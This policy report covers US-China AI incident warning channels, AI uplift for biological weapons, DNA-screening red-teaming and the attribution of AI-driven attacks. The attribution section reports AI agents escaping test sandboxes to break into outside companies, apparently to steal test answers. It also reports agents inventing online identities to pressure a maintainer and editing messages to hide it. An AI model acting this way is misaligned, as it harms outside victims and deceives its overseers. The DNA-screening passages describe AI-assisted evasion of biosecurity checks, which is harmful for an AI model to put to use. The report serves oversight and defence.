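A hypothetical attack shows what information a US-China warning channel would have to carry. Early one Saturday, intruders lock patient records at 14 hospitals in five US states. They seem to be using an AI agent, because commands arrive several times a second and the malware is different at each hospital. Three of the servers used in the attack are in China.

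Hospitals in two Chinese provinces have the same problem. Investigators there find that the attackers prepared with an American model. Nobody has demanded money or claimed responsibility, so each government has some evidence pointing towards the other's country. About five hours after the first break-in, the American duty officer sends this notice:

> **Notice 1, Saturday, 06:40 UTC.** Please acknowledge by 07:10. We will send an update by 10:40. We have confirmed that since about 01:30 UTC, intruders have locked patient records at 14 hospitals in five US states. Some hospitals are sending ambulances elsewhere. We know of no deaths. We think it likely that an AI agent is running much of the attack and changing the malicious program each time, so a search for file fingerprints will probably miss it. The intruders enter through the remote-support function of the hospital scheduling program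 named in the attachment. They create a new administrator account and delete backups about 40 minutes later. Two hospitals stopped them by switching off remote support. We attach the internet addresses of 11 servers, three of them in China. Their location doesn't show who is responsible. We don't know who the attackers are, what they want or which model they are using now. We have found no sign that this is a test gone wrong, but we are still checking. We are not accusing any government. Are Chinese hospitals affected? Please preserve the records on the three servers in China. You may share this notice with hospitals, health authorities and CERTs, but please don't publish it before our next update. The attachment gives direct numbers for a duty officer, a technical specialist and an interpreter.

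The notice explains how to stop the attack but includes no exploit code, so a Chinese hospital can act on it without learning how to repeat the attack. It also leaves out the names of the hospitals, the AI company's account records and how American investigators found the servers. Naming the scheduling program carries some risk, because an intelligence service could look for the flaw and use it against hospitals that still have remote support switched on. But at least one group of attackers already knows about the flaw, so warning the other hospitals is probably worth the risk.

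Separating what is confirmed from what is likely lets the sender correct a mistake later without seeming to have lied. If the notice had said that an American criminal gang carried out the attack and investigators then blamed somebody else, China might have ignored the next notice. The request about the servers is the most urgent, because an owner who wipes them to remove the intruders could destroy the best evidence of who they are.

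A useful reply could be just as short. If China confirmed that the same intruders had broken into its hospitals' systems, American officials would have less reason to suspect Beijing, though a government could stage an attack on itself. The reply might also add something new, such as an address the intruders had used that the Americans had missed.

The two countries' computer emergency response teams (CERTs) could exchange most of these technical details without a special channel. But the CERTs may not be able to reach the people deciding whether to retaliate, and their staff may not know whether an AI test in another agency has gone wrong. The incident channel should therefore supplement the CERTs and copy technical details to them.

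### The record of earlier hotlines

The United States and China already have a line between their capitals, set up in 1998, and the Defense Telephone Link between their militaries, added in 2008. The 2015 cyber agreement also provided for a hotline on cybercrime. Ruhl and Karson and Koh describe several occasions when hotlines were used, or might have been:

| Year | Event | Line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
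| 1967 | Six-Day War in the Middle East | US-Soviet leaders' link | Both sides used it |
| 1999 | US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Beijing-Washington hotline | American calls went unanswered |
| 2001 | Collision of US and Chinese aircraft near Hainan | Beijing-Washington hotline | American calls went unanswered |
| 2020 | Chinese fears of an American attack | Defense Telephone Link | The top US general reportedly reassured his counterpart |
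| 2022 | US Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Defense Telephone Link | China left it dormant and cancelled other military talks |
| 2023 | Chinese balloon over the United States | Defense Telephone Link | China left it dormant |

This list may exaggerate the failures. Ruhl notes that most crisis communications are secret, and calls that ease tensions attract less attention than calls that go unanswered. Still, Chinese officials stayed silent in four crises over 24 years, which is too many to blame on technical faults.

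In each of those four crises, the two governments were arguing over something one of them had done. Beijing could stay silent to show displeasure or to gain time to decide on a position. In 2020, by contrast, China was worried and had a reason to listen. The channel therefore seems most likely to work when an unknown group has attacked both countries, as in the hospital case, and least likely to work when one government suspects the other, which is when a misunderstanding could do the most harm.

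Calls on the military line also require 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh. If the intruders in the invented case reached five more hospitals an hour, they would reach another 240 before the call began. The planned military memorandum on crisis communication might shorten this delay, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes it only as work the governments agreed to speed up.

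Political disputes have interrupted standing talks too. The military talks that China cancelled after Pelosi's visit included the maritime consultations that Godek and Elmgren use as their model. The talks resumed in 2024. A dialogue that can be suspended for two years may help the two countries agree on definitions, but they should not rely on it during an emergency.

### Why the nuclear risk centres worked better

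The United States and the Soviet Union had a better experience with their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. In 1987 they agreed to set up one in each capital to exchange written messages about missiles and other military matters. A State Department official runs the American centre, with a military officer as deputy. Karson and Koh suggest the US could run an AI centre similarly, with a deputy from CAISI.

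Under the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 routine notifications through the centres between 2011 and early 2023, or nearly six a day. The messages used agreed formats, so officers didn't have to negotiate the wording each time. The exchanges continued for about a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia then suspended its part in the treaty, but said it would still give notice of missile launches under an older agreement.

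The centres show that rivals can keep a line in daily use during serious disputes if it has a narrow purpose, permanent staff and standard messages. These numbers don't show that the centres would prevent a war in a crisis. Most of the messages were routine ones that a treaty required, whereas the AI channel would probably be voluntary. Washington and Moscow had also known for decades what a missile launch was, while Washington and Beijing have yet to define an AI incident.

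The US and Russia later agreed to send warnings about cyber incidents through the centres. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this link to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Russia received the message, but outsiders can't tell whether it changed Russia's behaviour. This supports keeping accusations separate from technical warnings, since a line can deliver an accusation without stopping the behaviour.

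The AI channel could start with a similar routine. Each side might send a test message every week and a short technical notice every month, perhaps about a publicly known attack method. If China stopped answering the tests during a dispute over Taiwan, American officials would at least know they couldn't depend on the line.

### False reassurance

Critics of such channels worry that a government could attack and then call to blame criminals or a malfunction. A denial alone is indeed weak evidence of innocence. Suppose American officials think there is a 30% chance that Beijing is behind the hospital attack. If an innocent government would always deny it and a guilty one would deny it 90% of the time, a denial lowers the probability only to about 28%.

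Evidence can change the estimate more than a telephone call can. Suppose China hands over the records from the three servers, which an innocent government would do 80% of the time and a guilty one 20%. The probability that the Chinese government is guilty then falls to about 10%. These numbers are invented, and a capable intelligence service could forge the records. But the example illustrates why a notice should contain facts that the recipient can check on its own networks, and why neither side should call off its investigation because of a telephone call.

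The channel could also make politicians complacent. A minister might point to it when asked why hospitals still run old software. The best protection is to publish how often test messages receive a prompt answer, without revealing what real notices contain. Poor results would be embarrassing but would discourage anyone from treating an unreliable line as a defence.

### Intelligence gathering

Every notice reveals something about the sender. In the hospital case, China would learn roughly how quickly American investigators noticed the attack and which of the attackers' servers they had found. It could also ask follow-up questions to find out what else the investigators knew. The United States could do the same when China sent a notice.

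The sender can limit what a warning reveals about its intelligence capabilities by reporting mainly what the attackers already know or what the recipient could see on its own networks. Officials can agree in advance on what a notice will include and refuse questions about anything else. Some risk remains because even the timing of a notice shows how well the sender can detect an attack. Waiting a day would hide that information but make the warning much less useful. Giving away a little intelligence seems reasonable when an attack endangers patients, but may not be when the attackers have stolen business records.

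### Bargaining leverage

China has previously sought concessions for taking part in joint mechanisms, and Karson and Koh expect American officials to worry that it will do so again. China might ask Washington to relax chip controls before agreeing to open the channel, or threaten to close it after an arms sale to Taiwan. The United States could use the same tactic.

Karson and Koh answer that if both sides believe they need the channel, neither can easily demand concessions in return for taking part. They see signs that both sides believe this. Mythos alarmed officials and experts in both countries, Xi has repeatedly called for systems to warn of technological risks, and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

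Events in November give this argument some support. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety. But he did not publicly promise to open the channel, so it is too early to know whether China will ask for something in return.

A shared fear of attack may also be enough to open a channel but not to keep it open. During a quarrel, a leader may close it because showing anger matters more to them than a warning that might come next month. The governments could make this less likely by giving the channel its own staff and budget, separate from the trade talks, and by agreeing to continue emergency notices even if other meetings stop. China would lose little by breaking that promise. The United States should keep sending notices about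 dangers to life even if China stops replying, because intruders kept out of a Chinese hospital can't use its network to attack American hospitals.

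## Does cooperation on cyberattacks carry over to biological and chemical misuse?

Some cooperation on cyberattacks carries over to biological and chemical misuse. Companies that sell synthetic DNA use software to check orders for dangerous material, and in 2023 researchers found a flaw in that software and fixed it much as they would fix one in a web browser. But no company can protect the public from a new virus by sending out a patch, and a detailed warning about a biological weakness may give an attacker most of what they need.

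### How the two problems differ

| | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | A software maker can often issue a patch within days | A vaccine or drug usually takes months or years |
| Warnings | An attacker's internet address helps defenders and is safe to publish | A description of how to make a pathogen more dangerous may itself be the weapon |
| After a leak | The secret loses value as people install the patch | The secret may stay dangerous for decades |
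| Materials | Attackers need little more than computers | Attackers have to obtain and handle physical materials |
| Practice | Defenders see attacks every day | Defenders have seen very few attempts |

Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first fully tested vaccines reached the public that December, which was exceptionally fast. Even if a future vaccine took only 100 days, an outbreak of 10 cases that doubled every week would grow to about 200,000 in that time if nothing slowed it. If governments heard of the outbreak two weeks earlier, there would be a quarter as many cases when the vaccine arrived. Early warning is therefore at least as valuable here as in cyber defence, but it has to concern the outbreak or the people behind it rather than the details of the pathogen, which few recipients could use for anything good.

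Biological and chemical attacks require physical materials, which gives defenders a chance to stop them after the planning stage. Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, so their harm is more limited than that of a contagious pathogen, and an antidote or decontamination can sometimes help at once.

### How much does AI help a beginner?

The largest laboratory trial found little benefit from the AI models of mid-2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants used a harmless virus, and nobody taught them the methods. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters.

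Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect on the core tasks, because far fewer people finished than the researchers expected. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

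With models of the same generation, beginners gained much more on tasks they could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 beginners on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also attempted. But the beginners had more time, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often scored higher on their own than beginners did using them.

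Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that beginners' lack of practical skill only partly explains the difference. They reread the laboratory trial's chat records and notebooks for one task, which began with a planning step that could be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked. The others often lacked one because the AI had given them bad advice. Of the 29 with workable plans, 12 (41%) succeeded.

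Sixty people got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who spotted bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes, so the trial probably understates how much current models can help a beginner. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak go further, arguing that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They base this on their own laboratory experience rather than on measurements.

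AI companies have become more worried too. In 2025, after its models' test results had improved, Anthropic added protections against weapons-related requests to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Companies report such tests in documents called system cards. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic thought this model could probably give people with basic technical training significant help in making known chemical or biological weapons. It still considered the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible". Neither of the two trials above tested chemical weapons, so the public evidence on those is weaker.

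The suspicious users Anthropic has described were scientists. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers biological misuse among other kinds, and Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports five such cases. In one, a scientist wanted help applying for a grant for experiments on a mosquito-borne virus. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the scientists had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. The company didn't name them, their countries or the pathogens, partly because it wasn't sure what they intended. Vaccine research can look much like weapons research. A utility can block a suspicious internet address without knowing who is behind it, but a government that receives a warning about a scientist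 has to investigate a person who may be innocent.

### The flaw in DNA screening

The screening software at most DNA companies looks for sequences similar to the genes of known toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether AI could get around this screening. They used freely available tools to redesign ricin, a plant toxin, so that its genetic sequence changed but its predicted shape did not. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning. Thousands of redesigned versions got past the software at two large DNA companies.

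The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council read the draft paper and advised against distributing it. Horvitz and Wittmann instead borrowed the procedure for coordinated disclosure of software flaws. They formed a confidential group of DNA companies, makers of screening software and biosecurity specialists, modelled on a computer emergency response team (CERT). In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalls that the major screening systems had a first patch within a week or two. The group then spent months testing whether the fix worked for other proteins, and told DNA companies worldwide in about July 2024. The journal *Science* published the full study in October 2025.

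For the larger test, the group generated about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins. Before the patches, detection varied widely between tools, and some tools flagged "barely anything", even among the designs most likely to work. After the patches, the tools flagged about 97% of the designs that seemed likely to keep their function, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*.

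The 3% that the patched software misses matters because AI can produce thousands of designs, though an attacker would still have to find out which ones worked. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the researchers made none of the proteins, so they don't know whether any would have been toxic. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the patched software without stopping the protein from working.

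In July 2026 the group published a harder test, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), which checked whether the patched software could still recognise dangerous designs from fragments. Two of the four tools did well without further changes. One of the others missed too many fragments and the other raised too many false alarms, but alternative versions of both did better. All four still depend on similarity to known dangers, so they would miss a working protein that resembled nothing on their lists. Design tools mostly cannot produce such proteins yet, but no screening tool that predicts the function of an unfamiliar sequence is ready for use.

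The group also had to decide what to publish. Some experts wanted full openness and others wanted secrecy, and the journal's reviewers asked for details that the authors had held back. The group published the main findings and gave the sensitive material to IBBIS, a non-profit biosecurity organisation in Geneva. According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), researchers who want the material must give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee reviews each request. The restricted material has three tiers: the designs, the designs with the screening results, and the computer code. Approved researchers sign an agreement before they receive anything, and an endowment pays for the system indefinitely.

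These restrictions do little to stop an expert who could repeat the work with public tools, but they keep a ready-made collection away from people who couldn't. Microsoft's approach is a good model for other flaws in screening software but a weaker guide to biology in general. The group patched a computer program, which a few software makers could repair and update for their customers. The group also had time, since almost nobody seems to be ordering dangerous proteins. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the two companies in the first test, put the number of people who have tried at "close to zero". If researchers found a way to make a virus resist existing vaccines, they would have no such group of suppliers to tell, and a 90-day deadline for publication would make no sense.

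### What states already have

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and possessing biological weapons. It covers agents and toxins however people make them, so it already applies to those designed with AI. But it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous weapons programme after joining. Negotiators spent years drafting inspection rules, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss cheating and could expose biodefence work and companies' secrets. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between transparency and security in other arms control talks.

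The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors who visit declared military sites and chemical plants. In 2023 they confirmed that members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. To protect legitimate secrets, a plant can cover sensitive equipment, and inspectors can set their instruments to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty. Inspections didn't stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. Similar inspections would be harder in biology, where a weapons laboratory can be small and use the same equipment as a vaccine laboratory.

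UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, deals more directly with terrorists and criminals. It requires every state to ban non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to control the related materials. A committee collects reports from governments and helps match countries that need assistance with those that offer it, but it can't inspect or punish anyone.

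None of these agreements specifically requires DNA companies to screen orders. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have each put forward guidance or legislation. The American framework of 2024 directed federal research funds to suppliers that screen, but by October 2025 the government was rewriting it. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations in 10 countries, sets voluntary standards.

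Membership of the consortium doesn't guarantee careful checks. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a test in which an invented organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus's genome from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test. Better software would not have been enough if nobody checked whether the customer existed. The 1540 committee could help by advising that the resolution's duty to control materials includes screening DNA orders and customers, but Russia and China sit on the committee and would have to agree.

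### What governments could safely exchange

| Information | Could share | Should usually withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious orders | The customer's identity and a general reason for concern | The sequence |
| Evaluation methods | The design of a trial, scoring rules and harmless practice tasks | Questions and answers about real weapons |
| Evaluation results | A broad band, with the type of test and user | The model's answers and the steps where it helped most |
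| Screening updates | Software that recognises the new danger | Examples that escaped the old version |

In biology and chemistry, suspicious orders are the closest equivalent to cyber threat intelligence. As IFP, an American policy institute, notes, an order shows what somebody wants and who they are. A customer whom one company refuses can try another abroad, so a refusal is worth passing on. More than 40 governments already do something similar through the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials. They tell one another when they refuse an export licence, and consult before approving essentially the same sale.

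Sharing every flagged order would do more harm than good. Suppose companies receive a million orders a year, 10 of them malicious, and their software flags all 10 along with 1% of the honest ones. Only about one flagged order in a thousand would be malicious. Companies should therefore question the customer first and report only the orders they still refuse, and governments should let customers correct mistakes.

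Governments could share test results as bands, such as "no measurable help", "help with some steps" and "enough help for a beginner to finish". This would let them warn allies without revealing how a model helps. They would also have to state what the testers measured, because a government that relied on the laboratory trial would have put the models of mid-2025 in a low band, while one that relied on the computer-based study would have put much the same models in a higher one.

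### Why classification gets in the way

Good tests of a model's ability to help with weapons may draw on what governments learned from their own past weapons programmes or from spying on others. Bucknall and colleagues warn that international cooperation on such tests could leak this information. The marks themselves can also be secret, because if a model works out a classified fact from public sources, an expert who marks the answer correct confirms it to anyone who sees the score.

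Secrecy rules also limit what close allies can share. An American agency can bar all foreigners from seeing a document, including British testers with security clearance. An ally that does receive a document normally needs the agency's permission to pass it on. Many employees of AI companies have no clearance, so a government may know that a model gives dangerous answers but be unable to tell the company which ones to block.

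Allies could work around some of this by keeping their questions secret and comparing only the bands. To check that the bands mean the same thing, each government could run its own secret test on the same older open-weight model. If Britain and the United States put that model in the same band, each would have more reason to trust the other's rating of a newer one. Governments could also use harmless substitutes in more of their tests, as Hong and colleagues did, so that most results don't need to be classified.

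Rival states could start by sharing updates to the screening of DNA orders. A state that wants a biological weapon can make its own DNA, so the United States and China would each give up little by helping the other's suppliers to recognise a terrorist's order. Xiao and colleagues report that Chinese and American experts have already discussed biological risks from AI in unofficial talks, and call for joint discussion of how to evaluate models.

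## Who can be held responsible for an attack carried out with AI?

A government has to identify attackers before it can arrest them or protest to the country behind them, although a hospital can act on a warning without knowing who is attacking it. Identifying the attackers, known as attribution, involves three judgements: a technical one about which machines and tools were used, a political one about who ordered the attack, and a legal one about whose act it counts as.

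In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), the political scientists Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan described attribution as a process that gradually reduces uncertainty, rejecting the common view that investigators either can or can't solve a case. Investigators work out how the intruders got in, then what kind of operation it was and what resources it needed, and finally who was behind it and why. Success depends on the investigators' skill and time and on the attackers' mistakes. Rid and Buchanan also treated the public announcement as part of attribution, because a government has to decide how much evidence to reveal.

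The legal judgement depends on further facts, such as how closely a government supervised the hackers it paid. Each judgement adds uncertainty. An investigator might be 90% sure which group broke in, 80% sure that a government ordered the break-in if that group did it, and 70% sure that a court would hold the government responsible if it gave the order. The chance that all three judgements are right is about 50%.

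### What AI changes for investigators

Investigators often recognise a group by its habits, such as the code it reuses, its working hours or its spelling mistakes. If many groups use the same few AI models to write their code, these habits become less distinctive. For example, investigators might start with a 10% estimate that a particular group carried out an attack, then find a coding habit that appears in 60% of that group's attacks and 2% of other groups' attacks. They should raise their estimate to about 77%. If shared models had spread the habit to 20% of other groups' attacks, they should raise it only to 25%.

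Attackers can also imitate one another. In 2018 a cyberattack disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Clues in the malicious program seemed to point to North Korean hackers, but researchers found that one of them was forged. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. A capable model could probably help less skilled attackers plant false clues.

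*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) warns that AI could make confident attribution impossible, by creating weapons that are hard to trace or by spreading disinformation about who used them. The paper describes a possibility rather than actual cases. Using AI can also create new evidence. In 2025, Anthropic's records of how customers used its model revealed the espionage campaign.

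AI companies' records help only if investigators know which company to ask. Fortune (2026) reports that Google caught hackers who had used a language model to find a zero-day vulnerability in a popular administration tool. Google did not name the model, but said it was probably neither its own Gemini nor Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Even if investigators ask the right company, its records may lead only to a stolen account or a customer of an illegal reseller.

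Open-weight models leave no such records with their makers. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, interviewed Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worried that criminals could attack Americans with a Chinese open-weight model and China would be blamed. But a model's country of origin is poor evidence of its user's nationality. In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate an intrusion that American models had carried out.

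Attackers still leave other evidence when they rent servers, move money and talk to one another, and a spy may overhear the order to attack. It may be harder to work out which person gave a particular instruction. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a group of AI systems in which 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly ninety agents each.

### An attack that nobody ordered

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know which model the agent used, or whether that model was hosted or open-weight, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. According to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, Hugging Face believed for five days that criminals had attacked it.

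Then OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible for the breach, The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in a closed environment, but they escaped through an unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test answers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

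The two companies linked the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among its agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. On its own, that name could have meant that somebody had hacked OpenAI too. The combined records made an accident a much more likely explanation.

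Other AI companies soon reported similar incidents:

| Company | What its models entered | How they reached the internet | Became public in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly Hugging Face | Exploited an unknown flaw | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Outside systems, in four incidents | Connection left open by mistake | Three on 30 July, one in September |
| Meta | One company | Configuration error | 5 August |
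| Google | Three companies | Test apparently set up wrongly | September |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement. The two victims it had managed to contact had noticed nothing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's incident to a configuration error. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) says Google's incidents took place in May, during a test by the security firm Irregular. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says Google did not disclose them for months, until the Wall Street Journal reported them.

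A foreign victim could easily have mistaken an accident during AI testing for a state attack. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. If that company had been Chinese, its investigators might have traced the attack to American servers, found no ransom demand and suspected an American intelligence agency. They would have been unlikely to suspect a test gone wrong, at least before that summer. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the attack on Hugging Face would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

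Because "it was only a test" is now a believable explanation, a government caught spying could use it as an excuse. A victim can check the claim against what the intruder took. At Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents read was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests, and a spy would probably have taken more. Independent reviewers can also examine the test's instructions and records. Both OpenAI and Anthropic turned to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, though the Chinese government might not trust an American reviewer.

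The model's own explanation is weaker evidence. In July Anthropic said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. It withdrew that claim in September after finding that the models had dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real. When researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Investigators also have to establish what a model's operators knew and what precautions they took, whatever the model believed.

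AISI, a British government body, had a similar incident in late July. According to its *Incident Report*, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a test in which AISI had deliberately given them internet access. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several online identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When somebody challenged the agent, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

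False identities and an apparent cover-up look like the work of an intelligence service. A foreign investigator who traced them to the British government would have been technically correct, but could still have got the political judgement badly wrong, because no official had ordered the deception.

### Whose act is it in law?

National law has a gap when an AI agent carries out an attack. The law firm HSF Kramer writes in *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) that a victim's duty to report a breach is unchanged, but that it is less clear how computer-crime laws apply to the agent's side of the incident. The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, argued that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law currently treats an AI agent very differently. A victim could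 instead sue for negligence. Hugging Face decided not to take legal action, so its case won't settle the question.

Under international law, a state's responsibility for an attack depends on whether the attack counts as the state's own act. The usual guide is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts and governments rely on them heavily, although they aren't a treaty.

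| Who carried out the attack | Is it the state's act? |
|---|---|
| A government agency | Yes, even if it exceeded its orders |
| A gang on a government's instructions or under its control | Yes |
| A gang whose attack the government later adopts as its own | Yes |
| A gang that the government merely tolerates | Usually no |
| A private company whose test goes wrong | Usually no |

Under these rules, the break-ins by American companies' models were probably not acts of the United States, while AISI's test probably was an act of the United Kingdom. The UK broke international law only if the test also breached a duty, and governments disagree about whether entering a foreign network without doing damage breaches one. The UK has long argued that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids such entry.

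It is difficult to prove that a state controlled an attack carried out by others. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this did not make it responsible for all their abuses. A victim would have had to show that the US controlled the particular operations. Lawyers still argue over how strict this test should be. Control is also hard to prove in cyberspace, where some criminal gangs include state hackers working in their spare time, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes.

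AI could make control even harder to prove. If a government gives a gang an autonomous hacking tool and a general goal, and the tool selects the hospital as a target, perhaps nobody in the government ordered that attack. A government that runs the tool itself has a weaker excuse. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* considers a state's responsibility for failing to ensure, while developing or buying a system, that the system complies with international law. The paper concerns military systems, but the same reasoning could apply to an intelligence agency.

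The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports on a workshop where some participants thought existing law was generally sufficient because AI changed the scale of cyber operations but not their nature. Others wanted lawyers to revisit that conclusion as the technology developed.

### What a state owes other countries

Under the principle of due diligence, a state can be responsible for an attack that isn't its own act if it fails to prevent or stop it. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but it ruled that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships.

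A victim who relies on due diligence can therefore avoid the hardest part of attribution, which is proving that officials directed a gang. *The Attribution of Omissions* (Schmid and Erceiş, 2023) argues that it is much more straightforward to attribute a failure to act to a state than governments seem to realise. The victim still has to show what the state should have done, which usually depends on what the state knew and could reasonably do.

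In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for cyberspace, which the General Assembly then endorsed. Under one, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. Under another, states should respond to reasonable requests to stop attacks on critical infrastructure that come from their territory. The experts also said that governments should substantiate accusations, and that an attack's apparent origin may not be enough to blame a state. A follow-up report in 2021 added that a state should take reasonable steps once it knows its territory is being used for wrongful cyber acts, but doesn't have to monitor everything on its networks.

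Many European governments consider due diligence a binding duty in cyberspace, while Israel and some others have questioned whether it is binding. Even as a voluntary standard, it suggests that when a foreign hospital reports an attack carried out with a domestic company's model, the government should tell the company, make sure the attack stops and preserve the records.

Before July 2026, the US government could have said it didn't know that a company's test might lead to an attack on outsiders, but that excuse is now weaker. In a letter about Meta's incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order the shutdown of a dangerous model, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's reporting requirement excludes incidents that happen during structured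 testing. Unless Congress changes the wording, a foreign government could still have to wait for a company to disclose such an incident voluntarily.

The 2015 norms do not mention AI. A UN working group open to all member states discussed cyber security from 2021 and adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025. The report recognises that AI could make malicious activity faster and better targeted, but creates no AI-specific norm. It also sets up a permanent successor to the working group, the Global Mechanism, to begin work in 2026. One of the Mechanism's groups can discuss particular threats, including AI, and another deals with helping countries improve their defences. The Mechanism decides by consensus, so a government that shelters hackers could block a stricter rule.

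States can agree that existing norms apply to AI agents without creating a new one. They could usefully clarify that a government should promptly tell the victim's government when it learns that a model being tested on its territory has carried out an attack, even if nobody intended it.

### Moving evidence across borders

The Budapest Convention, in force since 2004, is the main treaty on cybercrime and has about 80 parties. Its members must criminalise acts such as illegal access and data interference, and give their police the power to preserve and obtain electronic evidence.

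If a gang uses an American company's model and a Russian server to attack a German hospital, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets German police call a US contact point at any hour. They can ask it to have the AI company preserve its records for at least 60 days. To obtain the prompts, they normally have to send a formal request for legal assistance. In 2014 the convention's committee found that such requests typically took 6 to 24 months. A 2022 protocol lets authorities ask companies in other countries directly for subscriber details, but it applies only between states that have ratified it, once there are at least five.

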